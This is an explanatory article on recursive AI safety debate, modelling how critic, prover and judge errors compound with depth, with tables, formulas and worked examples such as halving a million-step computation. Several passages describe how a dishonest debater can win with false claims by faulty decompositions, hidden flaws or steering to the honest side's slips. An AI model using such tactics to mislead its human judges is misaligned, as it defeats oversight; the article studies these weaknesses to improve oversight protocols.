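# How small errors accumulate in deep recursive AI debates

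## What is a recursive debate, and where can its players go wrong?

A recursive debate is a procedure for checking a claim that is too large for a person to check directly. One AI system makes the claim and splits it into smaller subclaims. A second system disputes one of these, the first splits that subclaim in turn, and so on until the disputed subclaim is small enough for a human judge to decide. The judge's verdict on that subclaim settles the whole debate. AI safety researchers study the procedure mainly as a training method. They hope that rewarding the winner will teach a system to give true answers to questions its trainers could not have answered themselves.

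Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI. A person can supervise a machine on an easy task by demonstrating what to do. On a harder task, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, the person cannot demonstrate but can still recognise a good performance. On still harder tasks, even a finished and explained answer may hide a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may have flaws too, and so may the criticism of the criticism. Irving and colleagues proposed running this exchange as a game. Two agents take turns making short statements, a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents learn by self-play, as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the system can answer without a debate. The scheme depends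 on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues presented as a question for experiments.

Such a debate can be short because it never branches. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They do not go on to compare beaches and temperatures, and an agent that drops its line of argument to try Hawaii instead has lost. The full reason for the right answer is the tree of all points and counterpoints, which is far too big to show to anyone. But the single path that two strong opponents choose is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play once. Beth Barnes, who worked on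 OpenAI's later debates between people, described this on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a search in which one debater has a tree in its head and the other walks down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If the search ends at a sound leaf, one can trust the tree, but only as far as one can trust the second debater to find flaws.

### One path through a million steps

In *Writeup*, an account of their work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report that the loose structure of free-text debates between people often let the dishonest side dodge a question or steer attention elsewhere. They therefore made the recursion explicit. Each new round concerns one claim from the round before, and the judge's opinion of the final, narrow round decides the whole debate. The simplest version has two fixed roles. The prover, conventionally called Alice, makes the claim, splits it into subclaims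 and defends them. The critic, Bob, disputes the claim and chooses which subclaim to pursue.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a software review to illustrate how a debate moves to smaller and smaller claims. Alice has written a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces through the function. Bob disputes one step, a call to a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob answers that the production system runs a different version. The judge looks up the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

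Irving and colleagues also described a more regular case, a long computation. Suppose a program runs for 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) steps from a known starting state. Alice claims that it ends with the number 7 in memory, but Bob, who can run the program, knows that the number is 5. At each level, Alice must state what the memory held halfway through the disputed stretch, and Bob must say which half is wrong. If both halves were correct, the whole would be correct, so a false claim always has at least one false half.

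At the first level, Alice reports the memory at step 524,288. This yields two subclaims, that the program gets from the start to the reported state in the first half, and that it gets from that state to 7 in the second half. Bob compares the report with its own run and finds it correct, so the fault must be in the second half, and Bob picks that half.

The dispute now covers steps 524,288 to 1,048,576. Alice reports the memory at step 786,432, this time falsely. Bob challenges the first half because it begins in a true state and ends in a false one. The second half would be a poor choice because it begins in a state the program never reached, and Alice may have correctly worked out what would follow from there.

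At the third level, Alice truthfully reports the memory at step 655,360, and Bob challenges the second half. The disputed stretch is now 131,072 steps long, down from about a million. At every level, Bob challenges the first half if the reported midpoint is false and the second half if it is true, so the disputed stretch always starts from a true state and ends in a false one. After 20 levels it is a single step, and the judge checks whether the program's rule turns the state before it into the state after it. It does not, so Bob wins. If the program had really ended with 7, Alice could have reported true states throughout, and Bob would have arrived at a correct step whichever halves he chose.

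This works only for a deterministic program, where the same start always leads to the same end. Irving and colleagues warned that if each step involves chance, Alice can pick the chance outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. The memory must also be small enough for the judge to read. Barnes and colleagues showed that when it is not, Alice's descriptions of the states stay ambiguous, and an honest Bob may be unable to trace the error to either half in any feasible number of questions.

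### The terms, and the theorem of 2018

All the subclaims Alice could have to defend form a tree with the original claim at its root. The tree's depth, *d*, is the number of levels, and its width, *q*, is the number of subclaims at each split. A leaf is a claim at the bottom, simple enough for the judge to decide directly. A tree has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. The computation has depth 20 and width 2, so it has slightly more than a million leaves, and the judge sees one of them.

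Many trees are wider than the one for the halved computation. In the protocol from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Alice writes out a whole transcript of reasoning, Bob points to one step in it, and Alice then writes a transcript for that step. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) discuss a claim that rests on a majority of 99 published papers, each of them a subclaim. They use a simple function, agreed in advance, to compute the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. This function is a majority vote for the papers, while for the halved computation it requires both parts to hold.

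Theorists model human judgment as an oracle, which answers a yes-or-no question in one step and whose workings can't be inspected. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the debaters consult the oracle too, since a trained system can often predict what a person would say. Only the judge's questions require human time.

The same paper formally defines when a protocol works. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept it with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if the claim is false and Bob is honest, the judge accepts it with probability at most *s*, whatever Alice does. The definition requires 1 ≥ *c* > ½ > *s* ≥ 0. With flawless players and a flawless judge, the halving game achieves *c* = 1 and *s* = 0. Both conditions allow the dishonest player any strategy,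 but they assume the honest player follows its prescribed strategy exactly, so they guarantee nothing if the honest player makes a mistake.

To describe how hard a question such a game can settle, we can use complexity theory, which sorts problems into classes by the resources they need. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows like *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup> with the length *n* of the question, rather than like 2<sup>*n*</sup>. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find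 one than trying every possible group. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and problems that a program with a small memory can solve in 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. PSPACE includes all of P and NP, and theorists believe it is much larger.

Irving and colleagues matched these classes to forms of supervision, with a polynomial-time algorithm *H* standing in for the judge. A judge who answers question *z* alone can handle problems in P. A judge who checks an answer *x* from one AI system can handle problems in NP. If Bob may reply with a statement *y*, the outcome depends on whether Alice has some *x* such that *H* accepts for every *y*, in symbols ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*z*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues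 proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the right answer in a number of turns polynomial in the length of the question. The proof takes two lines because a textbook result already expresses every PSPACE problem as an alternating formula of this sort, with Alice's turns corresponding to "there is" and Bob's to "for every". The halving game shows similar power, since doubling the length of the computation adds one level.

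The theorem depends heavily on the condition of optimal play. "There is a statement" and "for every reply" describe players who find the winning move whenever it exists, however much computation that takes, so the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Li and colleagues point out that Bob has to determine which of Alice's subproblems is flawed, which can take far more computation than Alice needed to write them down. In some arguments, neither debater can find the flaw at all. Irving and colleagues called the complexity results analogies and conceded that, since no practical system plays optimally, near-optimal play is what matters. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest and only occasionally miss an argument, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

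### Where errors enter

According to Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, an argument tree can be faulty in two ways: a claim may not follow from the subclaims beneath it, or an answer to a subclaim may be wrong. Alice makes both errors. Bob can also choose the wrong branch, and the judge can misjudge the leaf.

Alice can go wrong in how she splits the computation. Suppose her first part ends at step 524,288 and her second begins at step 524,289, but neither covers the transition between them. The two subclaims can both be true while the conclusion is false. This benefits a dishonest Alice because Bob has no false subclaim to pursue. Barnes and colleagues show a subtler attempt in a worked debate about prime numbers. The dishonest side claims nine primes up to 20 (there are eight), then five up to 10 (there are four), then two "between 5 and 10". If "between" excludes 5, the last count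 is false, since only 7 qualifies. If it includes 5, the count is true but the ranges no longer fit together. Barnes and Christiano let Bob dispute how the subclaims are joined by adding to each round the question of which answer they support. In the model of Li and colleagues, a debater who proposes a split that the agreed function rejects loses immediately.

Honest provers also make bad splits, which helps a dishonest Bob. Barnes and Christiano wrote an honest argument about floating icebergs and judged that it would probably lose at one node, because its author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available. The answer was right, but the argument needed to be rebuilt around all the forces on the ice.

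**Alice's answers.** Now suppose the program really does end with 7. Alice reports this correctly but misreports the memory at step 524,288. Alice's claim about the first half is therefore false, and a Bob who disputes the true result can trace the mistake to one incorrect step and win. Prover error, written δ, is the chance that the prover answers one subclaim wrongly. When the prover is honest, this error helps the dishonest critic. If the decomposition is valid, a dishonest Alice must give at least one wrong answer to support a false claim. Only wrong answers beyond those it needs count as slips, and they give an honest Bob more false subclaims to challenge.

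At the second level above, Bob could have challenged the stretch after step 786,432. If Alice had worked out that stretch correctly from its false starting state, she would have had a true subclaim to defend, and could have won with a false claim by answering truthfully from then on. This is a wrong turn, in which the honest critic pursues a true subclaim although a false one was available. It happens at one level with probability ε, the critic error, and helps the dishonest prover. Under the original rules, Bob can't recover by switching to another line of argument, because an agent that switches concedes defeat. A dishonest Bob can also overlook an honest Alice's slip, but that makes the correct outcome more likely.

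In the theory, the judge is always right about a leaf because the oracle's answer defines what is true there, but a human judge can be wrong. A dishonest Alice wins if the judge accepts an incorrect step, and a dishonest Bob wins if the judge rejects a correct one. The judge error, η, is the probability of a wrong verdict at a leaf.

Because debaters influence what the judge sees, such mistakes can favour one side. Irving and colleagues tested a small, non-recursive debate in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters, one committed to the true digit and one to a false one, took turns revealing the pixels. The judge was right on 59.4% of images when the pixels were random and on 88.9% when the debaters chose them. Its errors on random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered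 on 8 and 9. The researchers suspected that this happened because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest side could not show the dark gap that rules out an 8.

In the honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew up for physics problems, the human judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a leaf before the honest side could win there. They thought this was probably too much to ask.

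## How quickly do small errors build up with depth?

Irving and colleagues thought their theorem could probably be adapted to near-optimal play by adding randomness to the model. The easiest way to add randomness is to give the honest critic a fixed chance of error at each level. This simple model is not a published theorem, but it gives a first idea of how quickly errors build up with depth.

Suppose that Alice's claim is false and Bob is honest. The judge is always right about a leaf, and Alice makes no mistakes beyond the false answers she needs. At each level some subclaims are false and some are true. As long as the dispute concerns a false claim, Bob takes a wrong turn with probability ε and picks a false subclaim with probability 1 − ε. A fraction 1 − ε of debates therefore get through the first level on a false claim. Of these, a fraction 1 − ε also get through the second, which leaves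 (1 − ε)<sup>2</sup>. After *d* levels, the debate ends at a false leaf, and Bob wins, with probability

(1 − ε)<sup>*d*</sup>.

If every subclaim at some level is false, Bob can't make a mistake at that level, so he does slightly better than this. But a dishonest Alice has good reason to keep the number of false subclaims low.

The formula assumes that Bob can't recover from choosing the wrong subclaim, because Bob is then attacking a true claim, and Alice can answer truthfully all the way down to a correct leaf. The judge would see the same kind of leaf if the original claim were true, so the judge can't detect the mistake from the leaf. Bob may notice the mistake one level later, but unless the rules allow backtracking, Bob can then win only if Alice makes a mistake while defending a true claim.

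*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) describes a similar effect in a model without recursion. Two debaters exchange arguments, and without errors they move steadily closer to the truth. An error parameter sets the probability that they accept an invalid argument. Once they accept one, they have ruled out the truth, and later arguments can take them further from it. Without errors, the most argumentative strategies are best at finding the truth in debates of any length, but with errors, less argumentative strategies do better in long debates.

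The table gives Bob's chance of defeating a false claim in the simple model.

| Critic error per level (ε) | 10 levels | 20 levels | 100 levels | 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

For small ε, the formula is close to *e*<sup>−ε*d*</sup>, so the chance of success depends on the product of error rate and depth. A debater that errs a tenth as often can go ten times as deep with the same chance, so 100 levels at 1% and 1,000 levels at 0.1% both give 37%. Bob's chance falls to one half after about 0.69/ε levels, which is 69 levels at 1% and fewer than 7 at 10%.

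One half is also the limit in the definition of soundness, which requires the judge to accept a false claim less than half the time. For this model to meet that limit, Bob's error rate must stay below 3.4% in a debate of 20 levels and below 0.07% in one of 1,000.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem with the same geometric form. Their Bob picks a subclaim at random instead of trying to work out which one is false. The weights for his choice are calculated from the function that combines the subclaims, and he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. Over *d* levels, Alice therefore loses with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. If the conclusion needs all *q* subclaims to be true, ρ equals *q*. In the halved computation, this Bob has an even chance at each level and wins about one debate in a million. A Bob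 with a 1% error rate does as well as this one would if ρ were 1.01.

Repeating the debate can expose a false claim even when Bob is unlikely to win any single run. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to show that a claim is false. They show that exposure is nearly certain after a number of runs proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup> log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question. In the simple model, a Bob with a 12% chance of winning each debate needs 36 runs to catch a false claim 99% of the time, and a Bob with a 0.004% chance needs more than 100,000. Both numbers depend on Bob's errors being independent across runs and on Alice never losing with a true claim. If she sometimes did, one loss in 100,000 debates would be very weak evidence that her claim was false.

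### Logarithmic depth and polynomial depth

Whether a constant error rate is tolerable depends on how depth grows with the size of the problem. An argument with *N* leaves that splits in two at each level has depth log<sub>2</sub> *N*. Bob's chance of winning is then

(1 − ε)<sup>log<sub>2</sub> *N*</sup> = *N*<sup>−*c*</sup>, where *c* = −log<sub>2</sub>(1 − ε).

At an error rate of 1%, *c* is only 0.0145. Doubling the argument's length adds one level and multiplies Bob's chance by 0.99. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles the depth from 20 to 40 and lowers Bob's chance from 82% to 67%.

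Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a decomposition of this shape for any proof that takes *T* steps to check, with width 2 and depth log<sub>2</sub> *T*. If *T* grows polynomially with the question's length *n*, say as *n*<sup>3</sup>, the depth is 3 log<sub>2</sub> *n*. A question of length 1,000 then needs 30 levels, and a Bob with a 1% error rate wins 74% of the time. Bob's chance of winning shrinks only polynomially as questions get longer, so a polynomial number of repetitions makes up for it.

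The PSPACE theorem needs far deeper debates, because the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* notes that a debate of polynomial length can recurse over a tree of exponential size. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2<sup>*n*</sup>. The debate halves the range at each level until, after *n* levels, one number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime.

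With *n* = 1,000, the question fits on one line, but the debate takes 1,000 levels. If Bob errs 1% of the time at each level, he would win about 0.004% of debates against a false count. The depth is still the logarithm of the argument's size, since the range contains 2<sup>1,000</sup> numbers, but that size grows exponentially with the length of the question. Bob's chance of winning, (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, therefore falls exponentially as the question gets longer. At the same error rate, his chance is about two in a billion for the primes below 2<sup>2,000</sup>. Repeating the debate can't make up for this, because the number of runs would also have to grow exponentially.

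In this model, a constant error rate supports debates of logarithmic depth, but the full PSPACE guarantee requires an error rate that shrinks as problems grow. To win 90% of the time, Bob needs an error rate of roughly 0.105/*d*, which is about 0.5% for 20 levels and 0.01% for 1,000. If the number of rounds grows as *n*<sup>2</sup>, a question of length 100 leads to 10,000 rounds, and Bob can make at most one error in about 95,000 choices. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem because it assumes optimal play, so ε is zero. There is no obvious reason for trained debaters to become more accurate at each level just because the question is longer.

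### Wider splits make shallower trees

If errors build up with depth, one remedy is to split each claim into more subclaims. A tree with *N* leaves, in which each claim splits into *q* subclaims, has depth *d* = ln *N* / ln *q*. Splitting the computation of 2<sup>20</sup> steps into 32 segments at each level instead of two would cut the depth from 20 to 4.

But Bob must now find a false segment among 32, which is probably harder than choosing between two halves. If ε<sub>*q*</sub> is the chance of a wrong choice among *q* segments, Bob wins with probability (1 − ε<sub>*q*</sub>)<sup>ln *N* / ln *q*</sup>, which for small errors is about *N* raised to the power −ε<sub>*q*</sub>/ln *q*. A wider split therefore helps only if the chance of a wrong choice grows more slowly than ln *q*.

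The error at width 32 can be about five times as large as at width 2 before width 32 loses its advantage, since ln 32 is five times ln 2. With a 1% error at width 2, Bob wins 82% of the time over 20 levels. Over four levels at width 32, he wins more often than that if the error is below 4.9%. He would win 89% of the time with a 3% error, but only half the time if the error grew in proportion to the width, to 16%.

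The break-even point corresponds to Bob searching a wide split by privately halving it. Given 31 reported midpoints, he could check the middle one, choose a side, and repeat, making five checks in total. If each check has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is 4.9%, so he gains nothing over halving in the open. To benefit from the wider split, Bob needs a better way to find the flaw, such as recognising at a glance which segment looks suspicious.

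A wider tree also doesn't help Bob if he has no idea where to look. Suppose exactly one subclaim is false at each level and Bob guesses which one. He has a 1/*q* chance of being right at each level, so his chance of being right at all *d* levels is 1/*q*<sup>*d*</sup> = 1/*N*. For a given *N*, this is the same whatever the shape of the tree. The theorem of Li and colleagues gives the same value when every subclaim has to hold, because the sensitivity ρ then equals the width.

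Programmers face the same tradeoff when they use a language model to find the step at which a group of AI agents went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) and *StepFinder* (2026) both consider three ways of searching the log of a failed task. The model can read the whole log and name the faulty step, read step by step until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half that contains the mistake until one step is left. Halving a log of *n* entries takes log<sub>2</sub> *n* choices, rounded up. A log of 100 entries takes seven, so a model that picks the right half 90% of the time would end at the right entry 48% of the time. Reading the whole log at once is more accurate if the model can pick the right entry more than 48% of the time. It also involves less reading, because by the formulas in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* the halving method reads up to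 about twice the length of the log in total. The comparison with debate is limited because no opponent is trying to hide the fault.

Irving and colleagues thought debate was good at handling choices among very many options. If a judge can compare two holiday destinations, a debate about the best one in the world needs only two moves, in which Alice names a place and Bob names a better one. They contrasted this with amplification, a related training method in which a person breaks a question into subquestions for an AI system to answer. Amplification's depth would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of destinations. Debate can be shallower because Bob finds the better destination without anyone having to see the rest of the list.

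Other questions need a deeper debate. Irving and colleagues note that an argument about the average of a large data set needs at least logarithmic depth, since the natural debate moves to smaller and smaller subsets until it reaches a single item. Wide debates can also require a lot of computation. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims and has to represent a distribution over all 2<sup>*q*</sup> combinations of answers, where *q* is the width. The bound on the computation for this includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is 64 at width 2 and about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> at width 32. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat width as a small constant that doesn't grow with the problem.

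### Errors on the path and errors anywhere in the tree

The exponent in (1 − ε)<sup>*d*</sup> counts only the choices that Bob makes along a single path. A system that carries out the whole task is much more likely to fail, because every step has to be right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out that a model with a 1% error rate per step fails, on average, after only 100 steps of a million-step task. If the errors are independent, its chance of completing all 1,048,576 steps of the example program is about 10<sup>−4,577</sup>. A Bob who errs in 1% of his choices wins a debate about the same program 82% of the time.

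This comparison is too favorable to debate, however. To choose the right half at the first level, Bob has to know what the memory held after 524,288 steps. A computer can find out by running the program, but a language model that had to reason through the steps would carry all its errors into its first choice. Its error rate would be high near the root, where the stretches are long, and low near the leaves. A constant ε assumes that Bob can judge a large subclaim about as reliably as a small one.

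A short path doesn't always protect an honest Alice, because a dishonest Bob chooses the path. Suppose Alice would misreport each midpoint with probability δ. If Bob can't predict her mistakes, he can use only those that happen to come up in the debate. A path has 20 reports, so at δ = 1% Alice makes no mistakes 82% of the time. But Bob may be a copy of the same model and able to predict where Alice would make a mistake. He can then steer the debate towards any mistake in the tree, which has 1,048,575 midpoints. Even if Alice would misreport only one midpoint in a million, there is only a 35% chance that the whole tree contains no mistakes.

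The published guarantees for an honest Alice therefore depend on how she would answer across the whole tree. Li and colleagues require that she can answer correctly at every node, although a debate visits only one node per level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require a single strategy that answers every query in the decomposition correctly, and they allow it to fail on only a small fraction of the original questions. In their result about trained debaters, the permitted fraction shrinks by a factor of ρ with each added level.

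The effect of a flaw off the path also depends on the argument. Barnes and Christiano found that even honest arguments about physics could be long and fairly conjunctive, so an error in any of many nodes could undermine the conclusion. They drew two partial trees of around 30 nodes each, and had expanded less than half of either. If a complete tree has 60 nodes and each has a 1% chance of containing an error, the argument is free of errors only 55% of the time. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a related difficulty in arguments that otherwise rest on several pieces of evidence. Alice might first have to restate the problem in more detail, and a mistake in that one step "could doom the whole computation". AISI expects most practical computations to contain at least one such point.

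### Which errors have to be independent

If Bob's chance of a wrong turn is at most ε at each level, whatever happened before, he wins with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*d*</sup>, even if his errors at different levels aren't fully independent. Li and colleagues prove their bound in the same way. They show that Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ at each level, whatever has happened in the debate so far, and then multiply these lower bounds across the levels.

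An average error rate is a weaker guarantee. Suppose Bob errs 0.1% of the time at 19 levels and 50% of the time at one especially confusing level. His average error rate is 2.6%, for which the formula gives a 59% chance of winning, but the true chance is 49%. For a given average, uneven error rates along a path always give a lower chance of winning than even ones. Alice writes the splits, so a dishonest Alice can look for one that will confuse Bob. An error rate measured on ordinary splits is likely to be too optimistic.

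Errors that cluster on certain questions don't build up with depth in the same way. Suppose Bob always takes a wrong turn on 1% of questions and makes no mistakes on the rest. At the first level, he looks exactly like a Bob with independent 1% errors, but he wins 99% of debates at any depth, while the other Bob wins 82% at depth 20. Repeating the debates favors the Bob with independent errors. With him, three debates about each question catch 99.4% of false claims and further debates catch nearly all the rest, while the Bob with clustered errors stays at 99% however often the debate is run.

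## Does the honest debater keep its advantage if both sides make mistakes?

The formula (1 − ε)<sup>*d*</sup> applies when Bob makes mistakes but Alice, the liar, never makes one while defending a true claim. A real Alice sometimes would make one. Suppose Bob mistakenly challenges a stretch of the program that Alice described correctly. She now only has to report true states, but she misreports the next midpoint. Her claim about the stretch leading up to that midpoint is then false, so Bob has a false claim to attack again.

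A two-state model covers both kinds of mistake. Like the formula it extends, it is a simple calculation, not a published theorem. At each level, the disputed claim is either false, which means Bob is on course, or true, which means he has gone off course. If the claim is false, Bob moves to a true subclaim with probability ε. If it is true, the debate returns to a false claim with probability *s*, which requires Alice to answer a subclaim wrongly and Bob to choose that subclaim. In the halving game, Bob's choice is easy because a misreported midpoint in a true stretch usually makes both halves false.

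Let *P*<sub>*k*</sub> be the chance that Bob is on course after *k* levels. One more level gives

*P*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = (1 − ε)*P*<sub>*k*</sub> + *s*(1 − *P*<sub>*k*</sub>) = *s* + (1 − *s* − ε)*P*<sub>*k*</sub>.

If *P*<sub>*k*</sub> equals *s*/(*s* + ε), this step leaves it unchanged. From any other value, the distance to *s*/(*s* + ε) shrinks by a factor of 1 − *s* − ε per level. The debate starts with a false claim, so *P*<sub>0</sub> = 1 and the initial distance is ε/(*s* + ε). After *d* levels Bob is therefore on course with probability

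*P*<sub>*d*</sub> = *s*/(*s* + ε) + (ε/(*s* + ε))(1 − *s* − ε)<sup>*d*</sup>.

If the judge makes no mistakes, this is also Bob's chance of winning. With *s* = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)<sup>*d*</sup>.

When Bob and Alice both have a 1% error rate, Bob wins about 83% of debates with 20 levels. He would win 82% if Alice lied without making mistakes. Her mistakes hardly matter at this depth because she rarely makes one that undoes an earlier mistake by Bob. At 200 levels, they raise Bob's chance of winning from 13% to 51%, which is still close to even.

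| Critic error (ε) | Alice's slips (*s*) | 20 levels | 200 levels | 1,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 82% | 19% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 83% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 98% | 92% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 98% | 84% | 57% |

In deep debates, Bob's chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. He ends up winning 91% of the time if he errs a tenth as often as Alice, and 9% if he errs ten times as often. If both err equally often, his chance of winning approaches 50%, and making both sides ten times as accurate only slows the decline. Bob's lead over 50% halves about every 34 levels when both rates are 1%, and about every 350 levels when both are 0.1%. In self-play, the debaters are copies of one model, so training that makes the model more accurate probably lowers both rates together. This allows deeper debates but doesn't improve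 the honest side's position in the long run.

Assuming equal error rates may also overstate Bob's chances. While he is on course, he has to find a flaw that Alice is trying to hide. Once he has strayed, Alice only has to tell the truth about subclaims she wrote herself, so the second row of the table may be more realistic than the fourth.

### A careless prover also loses with true claims

Bob's win rate against false claims doesn't show how much the judge learns from a verdict. For that, we also need to know how often Bob wins when the original claim is true. The same model gives an answer if an honest Alice slips at rate *s* and a dishonest Bob loses the trail of a falsehood at rate ε. The debate now starts in the other state, and Bob wins with probability

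(*s*/(*s* + ε))(1 − (1 − *s* − ε)<sup>*d*</sup>).

Subtracting this from his chance against a false claim gives exactly (1 − *s* − ε)<sup>*d*</sup>. So the difference between true and false claims depends on the sum of the two error rates, and it shrinks with every level, whichever side is more accurate.

This makes the fourth row of the table much less encouraging. Bob wins 92% of 200-level debates about false claims, but he also wins 81% of those about true ones. Alice's carelessness helps him in both cases. It would help the judge only if a dishonest Alice slipped more often than an honest one, and there is no obvious reason why she would. The rate *s* applies when the disputed claim is true, and in that case both an honest and a dishonest Alice are trying to give true answers.

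With both rates at 1%, Bob wins 83% of 20-level debates about false claims and 17% of those about true ones. If the debates were independent, the majority verdict of five would be right 96% of the time. At 200 levels, Bob's win rates are 51% and 49%, and a majority vote would need about 8,700 debates to be right 95% of the time.

### How likely is an honest prover to slip?

At each level, Alice answers *q* subclaims, and each answer is wrong with probability δ. A hostile Bob needs only one wrong answer. The chance that she gives him one is at most *q*δ at a single level, and over *d* levels at most

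*qd*δ.

This bound comes from adding up the chance of each mistake, so it holds even if the mistakes are not independent. But it assumes that Bob can't foresee them and steer the debate towards them.

In a debate with 10 subclaims per level and 20 levels, Alice gives 200 answers. If each is wrong 0.1% of the time, the bound on her chance of giving at least one wrong answer is 20%, and the exact chance is 18% if her mistakes are independent. An honest Bob who chooses the wrong subclaim at 0.1% of levels would lose only 2% of debates of the same depth against a liar who makes no mistakes. If Alice's error rate rises to 1%, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless, but with independent mistakes she would have an 87% chance of giving at least one wrong answer. She has fewer chances to make a mistake when the computation is halved at each level, because one midpoint answers both subclaims and she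 makes 20 reports instead of 40.

The roles differ because at each level Bob makes one choice, while Alice gives *q* answers that all have to be right. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, for example, the bound on an honest Alice's running time includes the time to solve *q* subproblems at each of *d* levels, while Bob picks a subclaim at random and doesn't have to solve any. A hostile Bob can still win by picking one wrong answer, even if that error wouldn't change the conclusion.

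In other protocols, the roles may be more equal than the bound suggests. If Bob has to check all *q* answers to find a false subclaim, he also has *q* chances to make a mistake. He can overlook the false answer or mistake a true one for false. His error rate per level could then be nearly *q*δ, about the same as Alice's.

An honest Bob's error can let a lie through, while an honest Alice's error only makes the debate less useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this distinction in their prover-estimator protocol, where Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims and Alice chooses which one to pursue. They need Alice to have a stable argument and correct answers only to show that she can win with the truth, and their guarantee against a dishonest Alice requires neither.

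Training gives a system little incentive to prefer true answers if they often lose. The rewards in the prover-estimator protocol make this a severe problem. When an honest Alice can answer everything, her guaranteed expected reward is 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, which is 1/4,096 for a stability of ρ = 4 and a depth of *d* = 5. When she can't, she may lose as much as 1, which cancels the guaranteed reward from 4,096 questions she can answer fully. The theorem guarantees that trained debaters answer more than 95% of questions correctly only if she falls short on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million.

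### A model in which debaters can stop arguing

A recursive debate has to continue to a leaf, but *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* studies debates in which debaters can run out of arguments or refuse to argue. Two debaters hold opinions on three propositions, each of which is true or false, so there are eight possible positions, one of them entirely correct. The debaters start at random positions. At each step, a randomly chosen debater may argue. An argument might be "if the first proposition is true and the second is false, then the third is true", and it permanently rules out the one position that contradicts it. A debater whose position is ruled out moves to the nearest remaining one. After each argument, the debate may end at random.

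The debaters have 17 strategies. Sixteen combine a rule for choosing premises with a rule for choosing conclusions, both based on what the speaker or the opponent believes, and the seventeenth is to refuse to debate. The boldest strategies are to argue from premises that one debater accepts to a conclusion that the same debater rejects, which forces that debater to change position. A debater's score rises with each true belief it holds at the end and falls with each change of mind. Because there are only three propositions, the researchers could calculate the expected results exactly, using a Markov chain with 2,816 states, or more than 4,000 once they allowed errors.

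Errors are invalid arguments, which rule out the entirely correct position. The error parameter, α, is the weight of invalid arguments relative to valid ones when a debater has both. If a debater has only invalid arguments, α is the probability that it uses one.

The second part of that definition explains why bold strategies do badly in long debates. A debater who has reached the correct position, and whose strategy is to refute their own views, has only invalid arguments left. If α is 10%, each of their turns has a 10% chance of ruling out the truth while other positions remain, and the truth would survive 20 such turns only 12% of the time. As in the formula (1 − ε)<sup>*d*</sup>, the debater can't recover the truth after losing it. Accuracy stays above zero because a debater who has lost the correct position can still be right about two propositions out of three.

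Less argumentative strategies can end in a stalemate, where neither side has anything left to say. A stalemate only prevents progress when debaters make no errors, but when they do make errors it can also protect what they have already found, which is why these strategies do better in long debates. Errors also change which strategies debaters adopt for their own benefit. At substantial error rates, refusing to debate becomes the equilibrium across much of the range of settings, and debaters who refuse are right about half of the propositions on average. Debaters who don't refuse are more likely to use strategies in which at least one side doesn't have to change its mind.

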